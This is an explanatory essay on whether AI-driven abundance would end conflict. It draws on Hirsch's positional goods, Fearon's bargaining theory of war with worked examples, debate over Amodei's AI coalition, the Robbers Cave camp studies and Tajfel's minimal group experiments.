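AI might make food and houses abundant and leave people competing for what it could not multiply, such as authority over other people. A government uses this authority when it bans a minority's language. Two groups that don't care how they compare with each other could still clash over this authority if each wanted to make the rules for both.

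### Goods in fixed supply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in his 1976 book *Social Limits to Growth*, but never defined it clearly. Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who uses it for goods that people judge largely by comparison. According to the philosopher Tyssedal's *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch meant the term more broadly, to cover scarce goods whose supply can be increased little, if at all, without lowering their quality. Tyssedal suggests calling these "fixed supply goods". They include seashore, which people value for the sea and would compete for even if nobody cared about status.

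Supply can be fixed for several reasons. Nobody can make more old master paintings. A medal loses its value if everyone gets one, and crowds spoil a quiet holiday village even if it stays as beautiful. Hirsch thought leadership suffers from crowding too, because sharing it is less enjoyable than leading alone.

He argued that growth draws people towards such goods. Once most people had enough food, clothing and shelter, they began to want things that had been out of reach, such as suburban houses, land for leisure and top jobs. Growth could not supply these to everyone, so suburbs became crowded, land went to the highest bidders, and applicants spent extra years in education to compete for the same number of top jobs.

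Suppose 100 families each want one of the ten houses overlooking a bay. If every family's income rose 1000-fold, the ten richest could still outbid the rest, and only the price would change. If AI also made everything else nearly free, families would have little else to spend money on and might bid even more.

Hirsch thought people cared less about who got how much while growth was making everyone better off. He feared that competition for goods in fixed supply would revive political disputes over distribution and "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", replacing the shared gains Adam Smith described with the struggle of all against all that Thomas Hobbes described.

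Some of this rivalry would probably survive abundance, but it is less certain that it would grow. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, points out that prices change as people get richer, which may more than cancel any shift towards seeking status. For example, if a family's neighbours have also become richer, outspending them costs more, and the family may decide not to bother. The paper finds no reason to assume that richer societies will seek status more.

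The supply of some goods is also less fixed than it seems. Cheap, fast transport could put many more beaches within an hour of a city. A perfect copy of a painting might satisfy someone who only wants to look at it, but it is harder to think of a substitute for governing a country.

Most of the competition Hirsch described is peaceful. Families who fail to get a house on the bay may envy the owners, but they accept the sale because property law settles who owns what. Violence is more likely where rivals accept no common authority, as when two states claim the same strait, or where losing an election means another ethnic group controls the police. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, a post on an online forum, suggests that many people and institutions value power for its own sake and might not be satisfied with a share of AI's material benefits. It therefore recommends agreements to share power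 as well.

### More minds to feed

Ordinary goods could become scarce again if the number of people or machines using them grew fast enough. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this argument in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a response to Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*. Evolution requires only that some things reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits responsible. An AI system that could copy itself and pass its basic design on to the copies would meet those conditions. If the copies multiplied faster than they disappeared, their number would grow exponentially.

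If AI made an economy 1000 times larger, a human population growing by 1 percent a year would take almost 700 years to bring output per person back to its original level. A population of digital minds that doubled every year would take ten years. Expanding into space would only delay the problem. Even if the expansion happened at the speed of light, the volume within reach would grow with the cube of time, so it would be 1000 times larger after 100 years than after ten. Over the same 90 years, a population that doubled annually would grow by a factor of about 10²⁷.

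Schwitzgebel thinks a single fast-growing lineage would be enough to cause this, even if nobody wanted a large family, because everyone else would then have to compete with it for energy and space. He grants that birth rates in rich countries have fallen but suspects this is temporary.

He does not predict that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. His argument assumes that nobody stops the first such lineage. Digital minds need chips and electricity, and a government that controlled both could limit how many copies anyone made. But a country with more digital workers would probably be richer and stronger, so each government would want to be sure that its rivals were keeping to the same limit.

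### Why scarcity alone does not explain war

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a dispute over something only one side can have does not by itself give the two sides a reason to fight. War brings losses to both, so they would do better to agree beforehand on roughly the division they expect from fighting.

Suppose that A and B dispute a pie of size 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. A prefers any share above 0.4 to war, and B prefers any split that leaves A with less than 0.6. Every split between those two figures is better than war for both. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both prefer any peaceful share for A between

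*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

The gap between these limits equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a deal acceptable to both always exists if war causes any loss. Fearon shows that the range of acceptable deals is even wider when leaders dislike risk.

The pie in this example is fixed, yet the two sides have no need to fight, so scarcity alone cannot explain war. This counts against Hassabis's hope, because ending scarcity would not remove whatever stops people from settling their disputes. It also counts against the pessimists' view, because rivals can bargain over rank and territory too. The bargain need not be fair. If A had a 90 percent chance of winning a war, B would have to give up at least 80 percent of the pie to avoid one.

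Fearon recognises that some leaders are irrational, and that others start wars because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He asks why rational leaders acting for their whole country might still fight, and gives three possible reasons.

Leaders may know things about their own strength that their rivals do not. If two sides are each certain of winning a war, each will demand at least 90 percent of what is in dispute, and no split can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not easily correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its boasts and revealing its battle plan would have ruined it.

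AI could make such misjudgements more common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could easily both believe they were ahead. But the paper also suggests that advanced AI could help countries check whether others are keeping to arms agreements.

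Another possible obstacle is that the two sides cannot divide what they want, such as a throne. Fearon finds this reason the least convincing, because rivals can usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in return. Powell (2006) goes further, arguing that even when the prize is indivisible, there are bargains both sides would prefer to war. But abundance might make offers of compensation less effective. A group with every material comfort may not give up a holy site for money, so its rival would have to offer something still scarce, such as a share of political power.

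The third reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it. Drawing lots for a throne can fail this way, because the loser might refuse to accept the result. The problem is especially serious when one side expects to grow much stronger.

### When growth makes a promise worthless

Suppose there is a pie of 1 today and another of 1 later, and the winner of a war today takes both. Fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1. A would win today with probability 0.8, but B is about to overtake it in technology, which will lower A's chance to 0.2 later.

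If A attacks today, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole pie today, worth 1. Later, B needs to offer A only what A could then get by fighting, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A attacks.

B could try to prevent this by promising A a larger share later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. Fearon stresses that a declining state in A's position attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept after its rival had grown stronger, even if it does not fear a future invasion. He thinks fear of such a peace made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, as Russia's army grew, but that there were other causes too.

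Now suppose the later pie will be 1000 times larger. Attacking is worth 0.8 × 1001 − 0.1 = 800.7 to A, and peace is worth at most 1 + 0.2 × 1000 − 0.1 = 200.9, of which only 1 comes from B handing over all of today's pie. To make peace attractive, B would have to promise A almost 800 of the later 1000, but B could get away with giving 199.9 when the time came.

A would have attacked in this example even without growth. But growth can also turn peace into war. If A's chance of winning falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, peace is the better choice when the pie stays the same size. A attacks if the later pie, *G*, is big enough that

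0.5(1 + *G*) > 1 + 0.4*G*

which is true once *G* is more than five times today's pie. The table shows what A can expect in several cases.

| A's chance of winning, now and later | Later pie | War now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8, then 0.2 | 1000 | 800.7 | 200.9 |
| 0.5, then 0.4 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.5, then 0.4 | 1000 | 500.4 | 400.9 |
| 0.8, then still 0.8 | 1000 | 800.7 | 800.9 |
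| 0.8, then 0.2 | 1000 in peace, 1 after a war | 1.5 | 200.9 |

In the fifth row, A's chances do not change, and peace is slightly better despite the enormous growth. Growth is dangerous here only when combined with a shift in power, because it raises the value of what the stronger side can later demand. AI could plausibly bring both at once, since the technology that expanded a side's economy could also improve its weapons.

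Other research supports the idea that a valuable future can encourage fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that war can be worthwhile in the long run, even between well-informed rivals, if an advantage now leads to a bigger one later. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested a related model in a laboratory and found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The experiment shows that this incentive can affect people's choices, but participants did not risk their lives or cities, so it does not show that the incentive would outweigh the harm of a real war.

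The worked example leaves out much that would favour peace. It assumes that war destroys none of the growth. If a war would leave the later pie at 1, as in the last row, A should not attack. But with a shift from 0.8 to 0.2, A should still attack unless it expected the war to destroy about three-quarters of the later pie. With the smaller shift from 0.5 to 0.4, an expected loss of about a fifth would be enough to deter it.

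The example also assumes utility is linear, so that the thousandth pie is worth as much to A as the first. Satiation favours peace here, as it does in Drexler's model. If each side wanted no more than 50 pies, B could easily leave A that many, so peace would be worth up to 51 to A, while war would be worth only 40.7.

Gradually diminishing returns do less to prevent war. If the value of a pie rises with the square root of its size, attacking is worth 26.0 to A and peace at most 7.2, because B would still demand as much as it could without provoking A to fight. But the advantage of war falls from about 600 to about 19, so a much smaller added penalty for attacking could deter A.

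### The security dilemma

Even governments that want only to be safe can frighten one another. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure. A missile shield, for example, harms nobody directly, but a country whose missiles could no longer get through would lose its ability to deter a nuclear attack. That country might respond by building more missiles, which would give the shield's owner a reason to expand it.

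Fearon agrees that this can lead to arms races but denies that it explains war by itself. Two frightened governments would still prefer a settlement to a war, so they fight only if something stops them from reaching one. If new weapons gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, for example, each side might doubt that the other would keep a peace agreement. Such weapons shrink the range of deals that both sides can safely accept.

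Rendall and colleagues accept that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict, but think that rapid AI progress could be deeply destabilising. They report worries that AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. Fearon has argued that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures. But a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still be quick to launch its own missiles in a crisis.

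Abundance could make rivalry over security worse, because cheap factories can produce cheap weapons. A country that no longer needed its neighbour's oil could still worry about what its neighbour was building.

### Amodei's coalition and its critics

Dario Amodei expects AI to favour health, but he sees "no strong reason" to think that it will "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace" (*Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Corr, 2025, *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*). A better weapon can provoke a rival to match it, while a medical cure provokes no such response. Amodei says that conflict is adversarial and that AI can help both the good side and the bad.

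He therefore proposed that democracies form a coalition, use AI to gain clear military superiority, and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported their strategy of promoting democracy. He hoped their adversaries would eventually prefer accepting the same offer to fighting a superior opponent. Corr, a political scientist, calls the plan an excellent start and wants the United States and its allies to adopt it within months.

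In Fearon's terms, Amodei's plan would combine generous benefits for a rival with a large shift in power. The benefits give the rival something to lose by fighting, and AI could make them very large. But the rival would have to trust the coalition to keep providing them after it no longer needed to, and could have a reason to act before the coalition became superior. Amodei compared his plan with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, North (2025) objects that this programme did not end the nuclear stand-off.

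Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei's later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on similar grounds. It objects to his claim that democracies can answer threats from autocracies only if they "match and outclass them militarily", and says he ignores the security dilemma. It warns that opposing blocs could turn a small incident into a world war, as they did in 1914. It also argues that a government can repress its own citizens without threatening other countries, and that the United States is more aggressive abroad than China.

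The criticism identifies a real danger, because Chinese leaders would have good reason to fear a coalition that openly sought military superiority over them, whatever its members intended. But holding back may not be safe either. Amodei fears that an autocracy could get the most powerful AI first and overpower the democracies, and a democracy that slowed down would have to trust its rivals not to take advantage. The magazine proposes international cooperation, which requires some way for each side to check on the other.

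A country in the lead could also try to make its own promises of restraint believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI against them. The paper concludes that this would be very difficult if they were confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it. In the case the paper considers realistic, in which they are unsure, it finds that modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

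Fearon notes that a rising state may benefit from giving away some of its new strength if this removes its rival's reason to attack. European powers that gained territory once did something similar by letting their rivals make gains too. A leader in AI might have to let its rivals control some of the most advanced computing power. Unlike cheap food or free medicine, this would give them a way to retaliate if the leader broke its word.

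## Did the summer camp studies show that scarcity causes hostility?

The best-known evidence for realistic conflict theory comes from three summer camps that Sherif and his colleagues ran for American boys. The boys at the last camp quarrelled over a tournament, with prizes that the staff had decided to give to only one side. They had so much food that they threw it at each other. But Big Think's article about Bostrom describes them as competing for food, and uses their quarrel to introduce a future in which AI provides plenty for everyone.

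### The first two camps

Sherif hoped that quarrels between boys would help explain quarrels between nations. In 1948 he wrote to his former doctoral adviser, proposing to make two groups of campers compete and then look for ways to reconcile them. Bazar's *Journey to Robbers Cave* tells the story from Sherif's papers. The boys were healthy, white, Protestant and mostly 11 or 12 years old, from middle-class, two-parent homes. They did not know the camp was an experiment. Researchers posed as camp staff, and Sherif played the caretaker. Parents knew the camp was for research, but nobody told them that the staff would try to provoke conflict.

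At the first camp, in Connecticut in 1949, the staff let the boys make friends and then separated many of the new friends into two groups, which became the Red Devils and the Bulldogs. They did this to rule out personal friendship as the source of each group's loyalty. Sherif and colleagues report that the boys' choice of friends soon shifted towards their new groups. Once the groups began to compete, they called each other "bums" and "cheaters". Some boys collected apples to throw at the other side, which Sherif described as stockpiling ammunition.

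To make peace, the staff had the two groups team up against an outside softball team. Sherif wrote that this "common enemy" worked, but Bazar says the peace was only temporary and the groups never resolved their conflict. Sherif himself disliked the method, because uniting two groups against a third can lead to a larger conflict.

The second camp, at Middle Grove in New York State in 1953, went badly wrong. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes it using the research team's notes and Perry's interviews with people who were there. The staff again split up boys who had become friends, this time into the Panthers and the Pythons, and the boys resented it. During the competition, both teams accused the staff of favouritism. They had good reason to be suspicious, because the staff were manipulating the scores to keep the teams level.

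As time ran short, some of the staff pushed the boys harder. When one winning team congratulated its opponents on their sportsmanship, its senior counsellor called the boys "soft". Staff members pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. A colleague who objected told Perry that the study was supposed to be like watching a rat in a maze, "But you don't push the rat." Then a boy found a notebook of observations about the groups, which confirmed a rumour that the camp was an experiment and that the adults expected the boys to fight. Sherif ended the study early.

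At first Sherif acknowledged that the boys had discovered the deception. Later, according to Bazar, he blamed "unfavorable conditions" and his team's "errors in judgment", and few people noticed the original explanation until the psychologist Frances Cherry drew attention to it in 1995. He based the conclusions of his 1958 summary on the other two camps.

Middle Grove counts against the view that competing for a prize is enough to make groups hostile. Earlier friendships cannot fully explain why the groups there did not turn on each other, because the boys in Connecticut had also made friends before the staff separated them. A more likely reason is that the boys at Middle Grove worked out that the staff were causing the trouble. A defender of the theory can reply that the boys turned on the people who were frustrating them, as it predicts. But that would mean a contest makes two groups hostile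 to each other only when they blame each other, rather than the organizers, for their frustration.

### Rivalry before the prizes

The team tried again in 1954, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. O. J. Harvey, the graduate student who organised the camp, picked boys who were good at sport because he and Sherif expected them to be more competitive, according to Perry. This time the 22 boys did not know each other beforehand, and the staff divided them into two groups of 11 before they arrived.

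For about a week, the groups lived apart. Each carried a canoe to its swimming place and cooked meals that took several boys to prepare. Sherif and colleagues report that the strangers quickly acquired leaders, favourite songs and rules of behaviour. One group admired toughness and swearing, while the other discouraged swearing, accepted crying and took to swimming naked. Two homesick boys from the second group went home, leaving it with nine members.

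Some rivalry appeared before anyone had mentioned a tournament. The first group found paper cups at its swimming place and resented the outsiders it assumed had left them, though the boys had probably left the cups themselves. When the staff let these boys wander close enough to hear the other group playing on the ball field, they immediately wanted to "run them off" and challenge them to a game. A boy in the other group, hearing the first group play, referred to them with a racist insult, although he had never met them and every boy at the camp was white. The first group had by then named itself the Rattlers, but the second named itself the Eagles only when it expected to play another team and felt it needed a name.

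This supports social identity theory less than it seems to. Both groups used the same ball field, which the Rattlers had worked to improve, so they did have something to compete for. Many of the boys had been asking to play baseball against another team since the bus ride to the camp, and Sherif and colleagues attribute their eagerness partly to the culture they came from. Wanting to beat strangers at baseball is also different from wishing them harm. The Eagles made no comment when they first learned about the other group.

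The day before the groups met, one of the Eagles, called Myers by the researchers, suggested that they might make friends with the Rattlers so that nobody would hold a grudge. The next day, before the first game, he called one of the Rattlers "Dirty Shirt" (Sherif and colleagues). The staff had already put the prizes on display, so we cannot know how he would have greeted the Rattlers if there had been nothing to win.

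### What the boys were fighting over

The tournament included baseball, tug-of-war, football, tent pitching, cabin inspections and a treasure hunt. The group with the most points would receive a trophy, and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife. The losers would get nothing, and no boy could win a knife on his own.

Sherif and colleagues openly describe managing the scores. They used staff-judged events, such as cabin inspection, to keep the groups nearly level, and they planned the final event, a treasure hunt, so that the Eagles would win. Harvey later told Perry that the team feared the Eagles would fall apart if they lost, because some of the boys were already homesick.

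For the first two days, the boys insulted their opponents during the games but still gave three cheers for the losers. But on the first evening the Eagles, upset at losing the tug-of-war, burned the Rattlers' flag. The staff timed breakfast the next morning so that the Rattlers would reach the field first and find the burned flag. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag in return, and fist fights broke out. That night the Rattlers darkened their faces and raided the Eagles' cabin. They turned over beds and took the jeans of Mason, the Eagles' baseball captain, which they painted and carried as a flag. The Eagles raided back with sticks and bats, then filled socks with rocks in case the Rattlers returned.

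By then, both sides had grievances that had little to do with knives. Sherif and colleagues note that they no longer needed to invent ways for the groups to frustrate each other after the flag burning.

The knives were scarce only because of the rules, since the staff could have bought another 11. The boys also seem to have cared about more than owning one. After the Rattlers lost the tournament, they raided the Eagles' cabin again and took the knives and medals, then offered to return them if the Eagles would get down on their bellies and crawl. The next day the Rattlers' leader, Mills, said he did not want the kind of knife that the Eagles had won. Others wanted knives, but not that kind, which would not have mattered to a boy who just needed something to cut with.

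The groups were therefore competing for prestige as well as property. This fits both social identity theory and the broad version of realistic conflict theory, which counts prestige as a resource. The camp results cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because every win raised a group's standing and also brought it closer to winning the knives.

The rivalry also affected the boys' standing within their own groups. Craig led the Eagles before the tournament, but he walked away from two defeats and pretended to be asleep during a raid. Mason, a better athlete who was desperate to win, took over. The boys suggested far more raids than they carried out, and none happened without a leader's approval. When the groups later became friendlier, Mason kept saying that the Eagles should do things by themselves, and the others followed him less and less. People who gain influence during a conflict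 may have reason to prolong it, and making goods cheaper would not change that.

### Plenty failed where a water shortage worked

The hostility between the groups continued after the tournament ended, even though everyone had enough to eat. The staff first tried to make peace by bringing the groups together for meals, films and firecrackers. Sherif and colleagues describe seven of these meetings over two days, none of which helped. At one lunch, the boys threw rolls and mashed potato at each other for eight to ten minutes, until the cook announced cake and ice cream. Some went to get dessert, ate it quickly and started throwing again.

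The staff then introduced superordinate goals, which both groups wanted but could reach only by working together. First, they secretly cut off the drinking water by closing a valve at the camp's water tank, more than a mile away, and covering the valve with boulders. They also stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They told the boys that it would take about 25 people to find the fault.

Each group searched part of the pipeline, and they met at the tank, many of them thirsty. They took turns trying to dig out the sacking for nearly an hour and offered one another knives and advice. The staff then finished the job with wrenches. The Rattlers let the Eagles drink first because the Eagles had not brought canteens.

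At this camp, how the boys could get something mattered more than how much of it there was. A contest had made them enemies even though they had plenty, and a shortage of water that they all needed then made them kinder to each other. The shortage could bring them together because the tank was three-quarters full. Once the tap worked, there would be enough for everybody, so neither group could gain by keeping the other thirsty. If the tank had held enough for only ten boys, they might well have fought over it.

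The boys were friendly after the water search, but at supper they threw food again. The groups' behavior changed only after several more joint tasks. Each group agreed to contribute $3.50 toward the $15 rental of the film *Treasure Island*, with the camp paying the rest. On a trip to a lake, a driver pretended that he could not start the truck that was supposed to fetch lunch, and the boys pulled it with their old tug-of-war rope. The staff also mixed up the tent parts, so the groups had to trade with each other to put up their tents.

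The boys also settled which group would enter the dining hall first, a problem that extra supplies could not have solved. Whichever group went first had to put up with taunts of "Ladies first." After the joint tasks began, the groups agreed to take turns, one of the solutions Fearon suggests when rivals cannot divide what they want. By the last day, most of the boys wanted to travel home on one bus. The Rattlers had $5 left from an earlier contest and spent it on malted milks for all 20 boys.

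The boys' answers to the researchers' questions changed too. The table compares their answers shortly after the tournament with their answers at the end of the camp.

| Share directed at the other group | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, at the end | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of friends | 6% | 36% | 7% | 27% |
| Choices of most disliked boys | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47% |

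Sherif and colleagues print 23 percent for the Eagles' final choice of friends, but their counts, 15 choices out of 56, come to 27 percent. The boys also rated each group on six traits, such as "brave" and "sneaky". Unfavourable ratings fell from 53 percent to about 5 percent of those the Rattlers gave the Eagles, and from 77 percent to 23 percent of those the Eagles gave the Rattlers.

The groups' bias towards their own members outlasted most of the hostility. At the end, both groups had stopped trying to hurt each other, but they still chose most of their friends from their own side and rated their own group overwhelmingly favourably.

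The staff also measured bias more indirectly. Shortly after the tournament, they had each boy pick up beans for one minute, then showed everyone a picture of what he had supposedly collected. Every picture actually showed 35 beans. The Eagles overestimated their own group's beans by an average of 11.8 and the Rattlers' by 4.6. The Rattlers overestimated their own by 3.4 and slightly underestimated the Eagles' (Sherif and colleagues). The staff did not repeat this test after the groups made peace, so nobody knows whether this bias faded.

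The staff did not ask about friends or collect ratings before the tournament. The boys chose over 90 percent of their friends from their own group, perhaps partly because they had lived with those boys for two weeks and barely knew the others. Unfamiliarity is a less convincing explanation for why they called the others sneaky. The team also had no comparison camp where hostile groups spent a few days without joint tasks, so the passage of time may explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the boys began mixing so suddenly at the water tank.

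Sherif and colleagues staged all the emergencies at Robbers Cave. After the water search and the film, they struggled to think of further problems in a camp where daily life had become routine, which was one reason they took the boys to a lake 60 miles away. Peacemakers in an abundant world might also struggle to find shared problems, and have to rely on those that remain hard even for rich societies, such as preventing a pandemic.

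### Did the staff cause the conflict?

In 1976, the social psychologist Michael Billig pointed out that the researchers were a third group in the camps (Perry). They were by far the most powerful group, and they decided who belonged to which team, what the teams would compete for and what behaviour to tolerate. On this view, the studies show what two weak groups do under the authority of a strong one, and leaving out the researchers makes the conflict look more natural than it was.

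Perry found many signs of the staff's influence. She says the staff supplied matches for burning flags, while Sherif and colleagues write that one of the Eagles found the matches. Staff were present while boys planned raids and did not intervene when boys bullied or shunned a member of their own group. At Robbers Cave, two cooks threatened to quit unless Sherif took a firm stand against swearing and throwing food. Boys who were used to stricter camps could easily have concluded that the adults approved of this behavior.

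One former camper told Perry that he and some others had destroyed an old piano by throwing bricks at it, and that no adult came to stop them. He had taken piano lessons for years and thought the behaviour was very out of character. Their target was not a rival group, so some of the destruction at these camps may have come from a lack of supervision rather than a clash of interests.

Sherif's team has a reasonable defence against part of this criticism. Its theory is about what happens when groups obstruct each other, so testing it required somebody to create the obstruction. The researchers disclosed that they had adjusted the scores, rigged the treasure hunt and timed breakfast so that the Rattlers would find their burnt flag. They also stopped several fights, and prevented a revenge raid when boys talked of using rocks. They conceded that they still influenced the boys, who always knew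 that adults were there and had the final say.

The failure at Middle Grove also gives the defenders some support. The staff there wanted a conflict and interfered a good deal to get one, but the groups did not turn on each other as planned, so pressure from adults was evidently not enough by itself. But this defence works only if the adults at Robbers Cave did not push harder or more skilfully than those at Middle Grove, and they had certainly learned from the earlier failure.

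In 1986, the social psychologist Roger Brown called Robbers Cave "the most successful field experiment ever conducted on intergroup conflict" (quoted in Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*). Cherry and Perry published their findings later, so his praise is not a reply to them.

The criticism is strongest against the popular idea that ordinary boys will split into warring groups if adults leave them alone, because the camp's staff did not leave them alone. It is weaker against the claim that people in authority can turn two groups against each other by making them compete. If anything, the staff's role makes the camp resemble the many real conflicts in which rulers decide who gets what and their subjects blame one another.

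The small sample is harder to excuse. Robbers Cave had 22 boys but only one pair of groups, and the boys within each group constantly influenced one another. A statistical test that treats their answers as independent therefore exaggerates how much they reveal about groups in general. Choosing athletic boys of similar backgrounds made the groups easier to compare, but it means the results may not apply to girls, adults or groups with a long history.

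### Attempts to repeat the result

R. Avigdor studied clubs of ten-year-old girls for her 1951 doctoral thesis at New York University. Sherif and colleagues report that pairs of clubs worked together on a play to earn money for club jackets, and rated each other favourably while they cooperated. Conflict began when some clubs got ahead of others. Two clubs threw the members of a slower club out of a rehearsal, and the ratings on both sides turned unfavourable. This suggests that the pattern is not limited to boys, though being thrown out could cause resentment even without competition.

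*Realistic conflict theory (RCT)* briefly describes a version in Lebanon, in which 18 boys from Beirut formed two teams, the Blue Ghosts and the Red Genies, each with five Christians and four Muslims. Fighting soon broke out between the teams, not between the religions. This was probably the camp run by the psychologist Lutfy Diab. If the account is right, a new team rivalry mattered more to these boys than a religious division they had grown up with. That doesn't show that the same would be true of their parents, for whom Lebanese politics had higher stakes than a camp competition.

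Robert Blake and Jane Mouton studied adults on training courses in the United States, where groups competed to produce the better solution to a problem. They too found that members overrated their own group's work and became hostile towards the other group. These adults lacked nothing they needed, so their behaviour also fits the view that a contest can cause ill will without material scarcity.

The most important exception is Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer's 1983 study of English scouts. The scouts already knew one another well, and their patrols competed at camp without developing the hostility that Sherif had seen. The boys in Connecticut had also been friends before they competed, but only for a few days. Long acquaintance, and perhaps an established tradition of friendly competition, may prevent a contest from turning hostile. This is much more encouraging for groups that share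 schools and workplaces than for countries whose citizens seldom meet.

### What this means for a world of plenty

Robbers Cave gives little support to the forecast that abundance would bring peace. The boys there had food, shelter, free time and several places to swim, and they became enemies within days because of a contest that only one side could win. AI could make the prize knives almost free, but only one team could still win the tournament. Governments and employers in a rich world could still make people compete for honours or positions, or for things they could afford to give to everyone.

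The camps do suggest that people could avoid some of this hostility by changing the rules. For example, a school with money for 22 knives can buy them all instead of holding a tournament for 11. But none of the three camps can show whether groups would live in peace if nobody made them compete, because the staff made every pair of groups compete. The closest Robbers Cave came to such a test was the short period when each group knew about the other but had not yet heard of the tournament. By the end of that period, the boys were already demanding a match.

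## What do experiments on trivial groups show?

Around 1970, Henri Tajfel and his colleagues studied how groups behave when nobody makes them compete. They used minimal groups, whose members share only a trivial or random label given by an experimenter and have no history, contact or common interest. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, reports that they planned to start with groups that had almost nothing in common and add one feature at a time until people began to discriminate, but people discriminated at the first step.

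Two other psychologists, Rabbie and Horwitz, had already tried something similar in the Netherlands. Brown (2011), in *Prejudice*, describes how they divided schoolchildren who did not know each other into "green" and "blue" groups of four. They told some of the children that there were not enough transistor radios for everyone, so a coin toss would decide which group got them. These children then rated members of their own group more favourably. Children who shared only a colour seemed unbiased at first, but the researchers found some bias when they repeated that part of the experiment with more children. The children therefore showed some bias even without a shortage or the shared luck that came with it, although these made the bias easier to see.

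### Klee and Kandinsky

Tajfel's first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school, who already knew each other to some extent, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The researchers showed them clusters of dots and asked each boy to guess how many there were. They then privately told him he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In another experiment, they asked boys to choose between abstract paintings and told each boy that he preferred Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers assigned these labels at random, as Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect*.

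Each boy then worked through a booklet, dividing money between two other boys identified only by code number and group. He could not tell whether he was rewarding a friend, because nobody knew who else was in his group, and he could never award money to himself.

On one page of the booklet, each option divided 23 points between a boy in the Klee group and a boy in the Kandinsky group, ranging from 18 and 5 to 5 and 18. Brown reports that members of the Klee group gave their own side an average of between 13 and 14 points and the other side between 9 and 10. The most equal options were 12 and 11, so the Klee members went about a third of the way from an equal split to the greatest favouritism the page allowed.

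### Giving up money to stay ahead

That page could not show whether a boy wanted his group to do well or to do better than the other group, because both wishes led to the same choice. On another page, the two wishes led to different choices. For a boy in the Kandinsky group, awards to his own side ran from 7 to 19 points, and awards to the other side from 1 to 25. The table shows six of his thirteen options.

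| Own group | Other group | Own group's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |
| 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 23 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 17 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If his own group gets *a* points, the other gets 2*a* − 13, so his group's lead is 13 − *a*. Each extra point of lead means one point fewer for his own group and two fewer for the other. Choosing 7 and 1 instead of 19 and 25 gives his own group 12 fewer points but turns a deficit of 6 into a lead of 6. If he cared only about his group's money and its lead, he would make that choice only if a point of lead mattered more to him than a point of money.

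Abundance would not remove this trade-off, since multiplying every number in the table by 1000 would leave it the same. A government that thought this way would turn down a cheap source of energy if the neighbouring country would gain more from it, even if it would make its own citizens much richer.

The boys' average choice on this page was between 13 points for each side and a 12–11 split in their own side's favor. Brown takes this as evidence that they wanted to be ahead, since they gave up six or seven points that their own side could have had. But a boy who cared only about fairness would have chosen the equal split, which already gives up six of those points. The average is therefore much weaker evidence of a desire to be ahead than the 12 points given up by a 7–1 choice, at the far end of the page, might suggest. A small minority with a strong preference for being ahead could also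 produce this average. If eleven boys in twelve chose the equal split and the twelfth chose 7–1, the average award to their own side would be 12.5.

To distinguish these motives, the researchers gave each boy the same page again with the groups reversed, so that awards to his own side now ran from 1 to 25. A boy who wanted the largest total, or the most money for his own side, would choose 25 and 19 both times, whichever group got the 25. One who wanted fairness would choose 13 and 13 both times. One who wanted the biggest lead for his own side would move from one end of the page to the other.

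Brown writes that people in these experiments regularly use only two strategies, being fair and favouring their own group, and do not consistently choose the largest total. Otten likewise says that fairness strongly guided the awards, and that the wish to be ahead outweighed the wish for profit only "in some instances". The boys who gave up profit to put their group ahead were also giving up other boys' money. Someone who would make a stranger in his own group poorer to beat another group might not accept a pay cut to do the same.

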